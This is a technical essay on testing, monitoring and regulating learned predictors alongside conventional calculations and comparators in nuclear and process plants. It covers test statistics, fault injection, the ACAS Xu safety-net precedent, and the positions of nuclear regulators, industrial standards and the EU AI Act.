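Engineers usually test a predictor on data kept out of training. If they shuffle five-minute readings and keep back a random 20%, about 96% of the test readings will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, and 64% will have both. The vessel changes little in five minutes, so a predictor can score well by reproducing neighbouring readings. Engineers get a fairer test by keeping back a whole operating period, as Tunga and colleagues did with fuel cycles.

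Even this test misses errors that affect all the data. If the temporary probe read 3 degrees low in every run, the predictor would learn the error, and its predictions would match the test readings because they contain the same error. Adelard warns that splitting one data set shows how well a model fits the data, not how it will behave in service.

Adelard also explains why a few well-chosen test cases reveal less about a learned model than about ordinary software. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values because they can predict what happens between them. For example, a heat balance that is right at flows of 9 and 11 is very probably right at 10. Learned models have shown errors far from any boundary, so they need tests throughout their range.

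The data should also include sensor failures and accidents, which are rare in plant records. Simulations can supply more examples, but they simplify the plant, and Adelard thinks it would be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data.

### Silent running

In silent running, a form of the parallel deployment described earlier, the predictor receives live readings and the plant logs its outputs, but nobody acts on them. This exposes problems that engineers may have cleaned out of the training data, such as late readings or a sensor that briefly returns zero. It makes sense to run the comparator silently too and log every flag it would have raised. At three flags a day, as in the earlier example, a month gives about 90, enough to estimate the flag rate to within about 20%.

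Silent running is much less useful for measuring missed errors. In the same example, a dangerous prediction occurs about once every five weeks. Collecting 3,000 would take about 285 years at one plant, or 20 years across 14 plants.

A silent predictor's proposals also have no effect on the plant. Suppose it proposes heating a vessel from 291 °C at 1.0 °C a minute, but staff hold the temperature steady. Its next proposal is still based on a vessel at 291 °C, whereas following its advice would have raised the temperature to 296 °C. Engineers can first use a simulator to test what happens when the predictor's proposals are followed one after another, and then let it act on the plant within a narrow range.

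### Injecting faults

Since real errors are rare, engineers can create them by feeding false readings or predictions into a copy of the system. The table shows examples for the vessel. The predictor's figure is usually 7 degrees below the calculation's. The comparator uses the higher of the two and raises an alarm if the gap between them moves more than 4.65 degrees from its usual value. In the last two rows, each affected layer uses the false flow reading in the vessel formula, which lowers that layer's result by about 9 degrees.

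| Injected fault | True temperature (°C) | Calculation | Predictor | Alarm? | Figure used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's output forced to 250 | 291 | 291 | 250 | Yes | 291 |
| Predictor freezes while the vessel heats | 297 | 297 | 284 | Yes | 297 |
| Calculation freezes while the vessel heats | 297 | 291 | 290 | Yes | 291 |
| Calculation's own flow meter reads 5% high | 291 | 282 | 284 | Yes | 284 |
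| Shared flow meter reads 5% high | 291 | 282 | 275 | No | 282 |

The comparator handles both predictor faults well. When the calculation is at fault, the alarm sounds, but the higher of the two figures is still 6 or 7 degrees too low. The alarm should therefore also stop the heating. The shared meter fault raises no alarm at any threshold, so the plant needs the separate meters described earlier.

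Engineers should also test the comparator with missing and late predictor outputs. Many programming languages represent an invalid result as "not a number", and checking whether that value is greater than 4.65 returns false. A comparator with a simple threshold would therefore raise no alarm when the predictor had crashed.

Simulated faults are quick to run. At ten seconds each, 3,000 would take just over eight hours and 30,000 about three and a half days. Choosing a realistic mix is difficult, because engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of.

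### Proving the comparator and drilling the fallback

A simple comparator is small enough to test on every possible input. If both temperatures run from 0 to 400 °C in steps of 0.1, there are about 16 million pairs, and a computer can try them all in seconds. The test program would check that the figure used is never below the calculation's under rule (c), and never more than 4 degrees away from it under rule (d). If the comparator has a memory, for example because it waits for two flags in a row, the test has to cover sequences of readings as well as single pairs.

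Proofs about neural networks are much harder. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computation required by one well-known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Even a complete proof that the comparator is correct is no evidence that the calculation's figure is right.

The fallback needs physical tests. For the vessel, staff could cut the heater at 280 °C, well below the limit, and record the peak temperature. The safety check assumes that the temperature rises 3 degrees after the heater is cut. If it peaks at 285 °C instead of 283 °C, the vessel is recoverable only up to 295 °C, not 297 °C, and engineers have to change the check. The test should begin with a false signal to the comparator, so that it covers every step from there to the heater switch.

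How often to drill depends on how long a hidden fault could last. If the switch fails at a rate λ and only a drill reveals it, then with a time T between drills

average chance that the switch has already failed ≈ λT/2

If a switch fails once in 50 years on average, the chance that it has failed unnoticed when it is needed is 1 in 100 with yearly drills and 1 in 1,200 with monthly ones. Monthly drills lose more production and wear the switch more, but they also give operators more practice.

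### How many failure-free tests are enough

For the comparator, a demand is a dangerous proposal that it should reject. If a system fails on a proportion p of demands and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, engineers choose n so that a system exactly at the target would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

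The table gives approximate numbers, including those for test plans that allow a failure or two.

| Target failure probability | Tests if none fails | Tests if one fails | Tests if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Engineers have to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. If they plan 3,000 tests for the 1 in 1,000 target and extend the series to 4,700 after one failure, the chance of accepting a system that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 times rises from 5% to nearly 8%. If they repair the fault instead, they have to restart the count because the repaired system is a new one.

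A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. One that fails on 1 demand in 2,000, twice as good as the 1 in 1,000 target, would pass 3,000 tests only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers this case and sets the number of tests by the width of a confidence interval:

n = z²p̂/d²

Here p̂ is the measured failure rate, d is the allowed error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ and d both at 1 in 2,000, the formula gives about 7,700 tests, with about four failures expected. The formula gives too few tests when failures are this rare. An exact calculation would require about 9,200 tests to support the target after four failures.

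In the classical sense, the 95% means that a system worse than the target would have at most a 5% chance of passing, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The probability that a system that has passed is good enough also depends on what assessors knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. For example, if 1 in 100 such systems fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the rest fail on 1 in 500, a system that passes 3,000 tests has only about a 75% chance of being one of the good ones.

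Assessors rarely have such precise prior knowledge. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask assessors only for beliefs they can justify, then calculate the lowest probability of failure-free operation consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

### What breaks the inference

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be as likely in testing as in operation. Suppose 20% of real demands involve a failed sensor but only 1% of the tests do. A comparator that fails on 1 in 100 failed-sensor demands and on no others has a true failure rate of 1 in 500. Its expected failure rate in the tests would be only 1 in 10,000, and it would have about a 74% chance of passing all of 3,000 tests. If engineers know the mix of demands in both testing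 and operation, they can weight the results to correct for the difference, but only about 30 of the 3,000 tests would involve a failed sensor, which is too few to show whether the comparator handles those demands well.

The tests also have to be independent. At one reading every five minutes, 3,000 readings take about ten days, and scale on the vessel's wall would affect them all. Salako and Zhao model such clusters with a number λ, the probability that one failure follows another. The chance of passing n tests becomes

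(1 − p)[1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

The table applies this to a system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000.

| Average length of a run of failures | λ | Chance of passing 3,000 tests | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (independent) | 0.001 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 22% | 6,000 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 74% | 30,000 |

If failures come in runs of ten, engineers need about ten times as many tests. Salako and Zhao let assessors include in the calculation their doubts about whether test results are independent. Using the example of a nuclear protection system, they find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

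Testers can also miss failures. If nothing measures the hottest point and testers recognise only half of the wrong results, they need about 6,000 apparent passes to meet the 1 in 1,000 target. Simulated tests avoid this problem because the temperature at every simulated point is known, although the simulator may not match the real plant.

Testing the whole system at once is sometimes impractical. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes how to derive a cautious limit for the whole system from separate failure-free tests of its components. A simple version for the vessel assumes ten dangerous proposals a year. If the comparator and the fallback each fail on at most 1 demand in 100, then at most 10 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.2 proposals a year, or one every five years, get through to the protection system, which has to stop them. Each part needs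 about 300 failure-free tests to support its figure at 95% confidence, which gives at least 90% confidence in the total.

### A precedent from aviation

Nobody appears to have published a complete test record of this kind for a learned predictor in a plant. The closest worked example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that looks up its advice in large tables. For horizontal manoeuvres, the advice is to do nothing or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The tables need about 4 gigabytes of memory, far more than most aircraft computers have. Neural networks can approximate the tables in much less memory, but with some errors.

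*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposed a hybrid in 2021 that uses a network only where a proof shows that it agrees with the table. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Engineers divide the possible encounters into boxes, with edges at the values listed in the table. They used 304,000 boxes for a reduced problem in which both aircraft flew at constant speed.
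2. For each box, a verification program tries to prove that the network can give only advice consistent with the table's. A fast method goes first, and slower solvers try the boxes it leaves undecided.
3. Engineers store the table's entries for every box without a proof. They call this store the safety net.
4. In flight, the software looks for the current encounter in the safety net. If it is there, the table's advice applies, and otherwise the network's does.

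The two best networks agreed with the table about 95% and 96% of the time, and their safety nets took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. Later papers disagree about the total size. Christensen and colleagues put the networks at 122 to 218 megabytes, while *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) gives about 65 megabytes for the whole system.

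Christensen and colleagues built a newer version for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They compared the networks with the tables at every listed point and stored every error.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
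| Total memory (MiB, slightly more than a megabyte) | 4.76 | 222.83 |

The networks were trained and tested on the same data. This is reasonable here, though it would normally be a serious mistake, because the table contains every case the networks will receive, so they need to memorise it rather than generalise from it. A poor network is just as safe as a good one but needs a larger store of corrections.

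The guarantee applies only at the listed points. The software rounds a live encounter to the nearest listed point, whereas the original tables interpolate, so their advice may differ between points. The 2021 method avoided this gap by covering whole boxes. The newer system is also much simpler than the real one, which could have up to 10,000 times as many states.

Average agreement is a poor measure of safety, as a comparison by Boniol and colleagues shows. The five earlier networks they tested matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the right advice was to do nothing, but in only 57% to 70% of states that required a turn. If nine in ten states needed no action, a network that scored 98% and 57% respectively would still average about 94%.

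A binary decision diagram is a good alternative that needs no learning. It stores repeated patterns in the table only once, and it reproduced the advice exactly in 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, compared with 944 for the original. Because it keeps only the final advice and not the scores behind it, it cannot yet handle several approaching aircraft at once. For a single aircraft, however, it strongly supports the sceptics' view that a conventional method may be enough.

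Researchers earlier proposed ten properties that safe advice should have and verified them on some of the networks, but Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten fail in at least one of the original tables. Either the tables or the properties need correcting, and proving that a network agrees with its table would not show which.

A plant could use the hybrid method for a predictor that imitates a slow calculation if the calculation has few inputs. Three inputs at 100 levels each give a million cases to check. Ten inputs at 20 levels each give about 10 trillion, which would take over 300 years at a millisecond per case. The method does not suit a predictor meant to correct the calculation, because it would count every useful correction as an error.

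### Monitoring in service

Tests before use cover the plant as it was then. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor for watching a learned component afterwards.

An environment monitor checks the inputs. For the vessel, it could reject a flow below 9 or an inlet temperature above 120 °C. Checking each reading separately is easy but misses unfamiliar combinations of individually normal values, such as high power with low flow.

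SafeML, a method described in *Q-SafeML* (2025), compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data and calls for human intervention when the two differ too much. One simple measure is the largest gap between their cumulative curves. If the flow was below 9.5 in 10% of the training readings but in 35% of this week's, the gap is at least 0.25. The threshold is hard to set because a harmless change of season can also shift the inputs.

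A health monitor checks the model for signs of trouble, such as unusual internal values or an output that changes sharply when the inputs change slightly. It can give early warning, but it depends on the model it monitors and may fail when the model does.

Behaviour monitors, such as the comparator or an interlock that restricts valve positions in a cooling system, check the outputs. They are probably the best type of monitor for a hard limit because engineers can often build them without machine learning.

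Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) divide runtime checks differently in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They separate checks on operating conditions from checks for departures from the training data, and group checks on internal states with checks on outputs. They tried the scheme on a system that finds the runway during landing, and they recommend comparing monitors using shared safety metrics. Separating the first two kinds of check is useful for the vessel because a flow of 9.2 may be within the permitted range but absent from the training data.

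### Tracking the gap between the layers

Staff can also monitor the average gap between the predictor and the calculation. A slow change in that average can reveal drift much earlier than the alarm on single comparisons, which is meant to detect large, sudden errors. In the vessel example, a shift of 1 degree would raise flags from about three a day to ten, an increase staff might attribute to chance.

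A running total is more sensitive. Let g be how far the day's average gap has moved from its usual value in one direction. Each day the plant updates

S = max(0, previous S + g − 0.5)

and investigates when S reaches 3. Small random changes mostly cancel, while a lasting shift of 1 degree adds about half a degree a day. Readings close together are similar, so suppose that a day's 288 comparisons contain only as much information as six independent ones. The plant would then detect the shift in about a week on average, with a false alert about once every 16 months. A second total can watch for shifts in the other direction.

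Staff still need occasional measurements from a probe or another independent instrument to find out which layer has changed. They should also keep the original value of the usual gap as a reference. If software recalculates the usual gap every week, a gap that widens by 0.2 degrees a week could grow by about 10 degrees in a year without triggering an alert.

### Retesting after a change

When engineers change ordinary software, they work out which parts the change could affect and retest those parts. Adelard considers this much harder for a learned model, because even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the result. Retraining may correct one error and introduce another in an apparently unrelated condition. Adelard therefore expects that the predictor will need to be completely revalidated after any change to the data, the model or the training process.

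Changes elsewhere in the plant matter too, because they can make the old test data irrelevant. The table suggests a minimum for the vessel.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained predictor | All predictor tests, the usual gap and alarm threshold, and the injected faults |
| New flow meter | The accuracy of each layer that uses it, the usual gap, and faults in the new meter |
| New pipework or operating range | The calculation against new measurements, the predictor on new data, and the fallback's overshoot |
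| New comparator threshold | The proof of the comparator and the injected faults |
| New heater switch | The fallback drill and the limit for a recoverable state |

If a retrained predictor meets the conditions for replacement described earlier, engineers need not revisit the safety argument for the check, but they still have to find out whether the new version is useful.

Frequent retraining also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. Suppose engineers produce 20 versions that each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and give each its own 3,000 tests. The chance that at least one version passes all its tests is 64%. If engineers reuse the same test period for every version, they also gradually select versions that suit that period. They need to reserve some data for a final test and replace it with new data after using it. A plant that collects data from one new fuel cycle every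 two years cannot do this for a predictor it retrains every month, so it should probably retrain less often.

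## What regulators and safety standards accept

Official bodies generally favour putting a conventional layer around a learned one, but little of what they have written about this is binding. Most binding rules predate learned predictors and don't mention them.

### The paper by three nuclear regulators

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote in a joint paper in September 2024 that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. This makes it hard to rely on such a component for any safety function. They suggest that confidence may have to come instead from the architecture, meaning how the component is connected to more dependable parts.

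The regulators think testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Although 3,000 failure-free tests can support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the regulators doubt that testers can cover enough of what a complex model might do.

The main architectural measure they describe is to have conventional systems limit the AI component's inputs and outputs, as the 810 kW limiter does for the vessel's heater. If some permitted outputs are unsafe, the owner has to show that the consequences are tolerable or that a sufficiently reliable independent system can manage them. A trusted calculation could be that system, but then the owner has to produce evidence that the calculation is reliable enough.

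The regulators also sort AI uses into four regions. The examples in the table apply their chart to the vessel.

| | A person can check the output before anyone acts | The AI acts with little or no time for a check |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1: the predictor helps staff decide when to clean the vessel | Region 2: the predictor sets the heater below a cap that is safe in every state |
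| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3: engineers use the predictor to choose the shutdown setting | Region 4: the predictor controls the heater right up to the limit |

In region 3 there is time to catch a mistake, but a missed one could be serious, so the regulators want a robust process for verifying outputs. In region 4 the plant depends either on the AI working properly or on more robust systems that can deal with its failures. A conventional limiter can therefore change a system's region as well as its risk. The heater controller belongs in region 2 with the cap fitted and in region 4 without it.

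Low-risk uses can still cause problems indirectly. The regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. If the advice is bad, the turbine trips more often. Each trip may shut down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

The paper is not binding. Its disclaimer states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance, and the regulators add that if one of them accepts a use, the others may still want their own assessment. An owner can't cite it as permission, but it is a good indication of the questions all three would ask.

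### The first RegLab exercise

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs exercises called RegLabs, in which regulators, plant operators and technology companies work through a hypothetical application together. About 30 people attended the first workshop, in Toronto in October 2025, and the project included organisations from seven countries, according to the NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. The participants considered a hypothetical AI system that monitored live data from many sensors for departures from normal behaviour.

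The system was meant to detect faults early, manage changing risks, schedule maintenance and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. The last aim is also the commercial reason for learned corrections to thermal limits. Nuclear News reports that the participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use. They suggested that rule-based layers or physics models could corroborate the AI's output in such high-stakes decisions.

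However, corroboration only covers the case where the physics model agrees with the AI. If they disagree, the plant still has to use one of the figures or call an operator, and the published accounts of the exercise don't include a rule for deciding which to do.

The participants also considered whether an AI system's explanations could be enough to justify trusting it. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says they concluded that explanations regulators can audit are essential but not enough where safety is at stake, and that several layers of defence are still necessary. That seems right, because a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong temperature. The exercise's report, released in April 2026, recommends working groups on how to verify AI, where its practical boundaries lie and how other layers should manage the remaining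 risk. So the guidance a plant would need to design a comparator has not yet been written.

NEA's *International RegLab Project* states that these exercises are not a regulator's endorsement of a technology, a short cut through existing processes or a permanent change to regulation. A second exercise, held in Korea in May 2026, looked at AI agents that plan maintenance, both under human supervision and fully autonomously. Its findings were not yet available when NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) described the event. The autonomous scenario is more interesting for rules about authority, because it has no operator to settle a disagreement.

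### The UK sandbox

British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the methods to the plant owner. ONR, the nuclear regulator, therefore had no AI rule to interpret when it held a seven-month "sandbox", a trial discussion of possible uses of AI, with other regulators and four nuclear companies. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the two cases they examined, both of which use learned models to analyse images.

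In the first, a model would inspect X-ray-type images of welds. A qualified radiographer would check every image the model marked as showing a serious defect, but only a sample of the ones it cleared. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects, at 95% confidence. A test on 29 such defects with none missed would be just enough to support that figure. A system that only just met the target would miss 1 serious defect in 10, and if the radiographer sampled 5% of the cleared images, 95% of those missed defects would get no second look. The developers also train and test the models without images of normal welds, so these tests can't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm on a good weld.

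The second case concerned radioactive waste. In one version, a model measures how drops of sludge change shape as they fall, conventional algorithms calculate how runny the sludge is, and qualified staff decide how far to fill the container. In another, a model identifies items that may be too radioactive for low-level waste, and a conventional gamma detector checks those items.

The gamma detector is a real example of a conventional layer checking a learned one, but it seems to catch only the model's false alarms, not the items it misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are too radioactive and the model finds 80% of them, roughly the detection performance that ONR lists. The detector would confirm those 40 and reject any harmless items the model had picked by mistake. It would never measure the other 10, which would go into the wrong waste stream unless a later step caught them. The companies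 want to match the existing manual process, which makes no such errors, so they would probably have to pass the remaining items through a detector too. Any comparator that tests only what the predictor flags has the same weakness, because it can't find a danger that the predictor missed.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. This finding is encouraging but weak, because ONR had limited information, took no formal regulatory position, and says an independent team would assess any real application. The systems' detailed design would determine whether they could meet the safety requirements.

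Some of ONR's wider advice is more useful to a plant with a comparator. If owners are unsure how reliable the AI is, ONR advises them to apply stricter controls at first and relax them where experience shows they are too burdensome. For the vessel, every heater setting might at first have to pass the calculation, and later only large changes. ONR notes that owners may have to build in this flexibility from the start. It also wants them to compare the AI with the alternatives over the life of the plant, which would make the sceptics' case for a conventional system a formal part of the process.

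ONR's summary of the research it commissioned, including Adelard's, comes closest to officially endorsing the layered approach. ONR reports that researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure AI by itself where the consequences of failure are significant, but that AI could work in a wide range of nuclear applications when combined with non-AI technology. ONR now sees signs that a suitable architecture may allow an owner to demonstrate adequate safety in some of them.

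Participants in an earlier UK sandbox, in 2023, had difficulty with the one-way rule because they found it hard to define what would make an AI output conservative, according to the magazine Operations Engineer. A higher temperature is always the cautious estimate for the vessel, but the cautious choice is less clear for a model that recommends when to inspect a pipe, because earlier dates can lead to extra inspections, which may expose workers to radiation. ONR said in that project that its guidance encourages a deterministic approach, which favours the calculation but doesn't settle how an owner should use it.

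### The American position

The NRC has no rules specific to learned models. In October 2024 it published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC's summary, the assessment found the framework generally sufficient for AI but in need of clarification in some areas. A regulatory guide describes one acceptable way to comply with a regulation, and licensees may propose another. A gap in the guides therefore does not prohibit learned models, but it leaves licensees without an agreed way to show compliance.

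The assessment found possible gaps in 71 guides. Nuclear Engineering International describes two relevant kinds. Some guides assume that a human will carry out an action, which could conflict with a system that does it automatically. Others cover special computations that a learned model could support where a suitable database exists. A learned correction to a reactor calculation would probably be in the second group.

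The contractor that did the assessment had recommended guidance on, among other things, testing for rare events, building fail-safe designs into safety systems and documenting learned computations. An NRC working group then considered nine options, which Dennis (2025) lists in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred various forms of staff guidance and a general regulatory guide. New rulemaking and making no changes were among its least preferred options. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete, and recommends early meetings with the regulator.

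In Fierce Network's *Op-Ed*, the commentator Steve Saunders objects that the NRC calls its existing rules sufficient while acknowledging that it has none for AI. The two statements are compatible, because a general rule such as the requirement for automatic protection applies whatever technology runs the plant. His objection is stronger if the general rules don't specify what evidence a reviewer should ask for, and Dennis's slides suggest that this is partly true.

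The NRC's 2026 web pages use "SI", for "super intelligence", where they previously used "AI". NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September and explains that both terms refer to the same technologies. The change adds no technical requirement.

The 2026 development with the most potential to affect learned corrections is a proposed NRC rule that doesn't appear to be about AI. American licensees can make some changes to a plant without asking the NRC first, but they need its review for certain changes to their calculation methods. The rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, was published in July. It would let licensees make such changes themselves if they had adopted an acceptable programme for verifying and validating the methods and quantifying their uncertainty, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look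 at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The article quotes the NRC as saying that this would allow "the evaluation of advanced modeling methods through structured processes". A learned correction might well qualify as an advanced modelling method.

The proposal was apparently not yet law in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the relevant executive order was a different rule, which lets applicants reuse evidence from government reactor demonstrations.

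American rules are stricter for protection systems. In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems, to its regulations. The standard requires safety systems to be independent of the plant's other systems, so a learned predictor in the control system could fail without disabling the shutdown equipment, whichever authority rule the plant chose.

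### What process-industry standards require

Chemical works and refineries follow a similar principle under two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety equipment in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. (The nuclear version is IEC 61513.) Regulators commonly treat these two standards as good practice, so an owner who departs from them has to justify it, even though they are not laws.

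IEC 61511 requires the protection system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a control failure can't compromise it, unless the owner builds the control system to IEC 61511 as well. The standard does not require a predictor and a calculation to be separate from each other. In most plants both would be on the control side, where the standard limits how much risk reduction the owner may claim for them.

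Two of its limits show how this works. An owner may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. A check that runs on ordinary control equipment may also count for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, however well it performs in tests. Suppose the owner of the vessel wants overheating to happen at most once in 10,000 years. Then

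allowed failure probability of the protection system = target rate ÷ (rate of control failures × chance that the check misses one)

| Credit claimed for the comparator | Calculation | Allowed failure probability of the protection system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 ÷ 0.088 | about 1 in 880 |
| The maximum, tenfold | 0.0001 ÷ (0.088 × 0.1) | about 1 in 88 |

The credit lowers the protection system's required safety integrity level from the second of the standard's four levels to the first, which is considerably easier to achieve. But the owner can claim it only if the comparator would still work after the control failure it is meant to catch, so a comparator that shares a computer with the predictor would probably not qualify. An owner who wants credit for more than a factor of ten has to build the comparator and the calculation as safety equipment.

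A learned model inside the protection system would be much harder to get accepted. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at every integrity level except the lowest. The standard was written before modern learned models, so it offers no method for assessing them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, begins to fill this gap. It classifies AI uses by how close they are to a safety function. The examples again apply these classes to the vessel.

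| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to decide automatically | A learned model triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system but unable to decide | A learned model looks for faults in the shutdown thermometer |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A learned tool helps to write the shutdown logic |
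| C | Outside the safety system but able to affect it indirectly | The predictor controls the heater, and its errors cause more shutdowns |
| D | Outside the safety system and kept from affecting it | The predictor's output is isolated from the controls |

Most arrangements in this field would be at level C. The regulators' turbine example belongs there too, since bad maintenance advice increases the demands on the protection system. Level B is easy to overlook. If engineers used the predictor to choose the shutdown setting and then removed it, the plant would run without any AI but might still have a wrong setting.

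The report separately divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for class III. A small learned formula that engineers can inspect might be in class I, while a large neural network would be in class II at best. The report also covers the Simplex idea, under another name, in its discussion of conventional supervision that keeps an AI system within safe limits and of switching to a backup that uses no AI.

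TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements to comply with. ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Owners and vendors could comply with that specification, but they would not have to unless a regulator or a contract required it. Nuclear plants may have to wait longer. CNSC, ONR and NRC thought in 2024 that standards specific to nuclear AI were unlikely in the near future, and Dennis reports that existing AI standards do not readily address the gaps the NRC had found.

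### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only general AI law among these texts. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. That covers power stations but not chemical works as a category. A chemical works could still come under a separate provision for AI in regulated products, such as some pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment.

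Whether the Act treats a predictor as high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned monitor that warns of overheating seems to fit this description, while a predictor that saves fuel probably doesn't. However, the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property. Under that definition, a predictor with authority to overrule a safety calculation would be hard to exclude from the high-risk category.

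The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, records, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. The Act therefore allows a fallback but doesn't require it to be deterministic, and the provider can choose the rule that decides whether the predictor or the calculation takes precedence.

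The infrastructure rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the product rules a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both because the supporting standards were late. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products. A plant owner should check the amended text of the Act before planning around any of these dates.

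### Where they differ, and whether anyone has approved an override

These standards and regulators apply different criteria. The requirements of IEC 61511 depend on how much risk reduction the owner claims, so few apply to a predictor with no safety credit. Duties under the EU Act depend on what the AI is for, and they apply even if a conventional layer would catch every error. ONR asks whether the whole arrangement reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the NRC asks whether the plant still complies with its licence and regulations. A capped predictor with a good comparator might therefore be easy to justify under IEC 61511 but still have to meet the full set of European duties if it counted as a safety component.

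ONR considers its goal-setting approach better suited to new technology than detailed rules, which take time to mature. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the American gap assessment partly supports this view, since many of the gaps come from guides that assumed a particular way of working. But under goal-setting, an owner may spend years developing a system before finding out whether the argument is good enough.

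None of these bodies appears to have approved letting a learned layer override an engineering calculation about a safety limit. The thermal-limit tool is in commercial use at Constellation's plants, but they still rely on the online calculation to determine whether a reactor complies.

Inspection comes closer. EPRI Journal (2025) describes a learned model that does the first review of inspection data from reactor vessel heads, including at a plant in Sweden. In field trials it flagged about 3% of the data, which left analysts with far less to evaluate. For much of the unflagged data, the model's finding that nothing is wrong is effectively final. But the model replaces a person's first look at the data, not a calculation, and its developers tuned it to flag too much rather than too little.

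They also froze the model after it passed qualification, because a model that kept learning would no longer be the one that had been approved. Freezing makes the model as repeatable as an engineering calculation, though not necessarily as accurate.

An owner who wanted approval for a real override would have to show that the calculation is wrong in a known direction, that the learned value is better across the whole range where the plant would use it, and that something else protects the plant if the learned value turns out not to be better. In Britain, the owner would put this evidence in the safety case. In the United States, if the July proposal becomes law, a licensee with an accepted validation programme might be able to build a learned correction into a safety calculation without prior review. The first such override could then be one that a plant approves itself and NRC inspectors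 see only afterwards.
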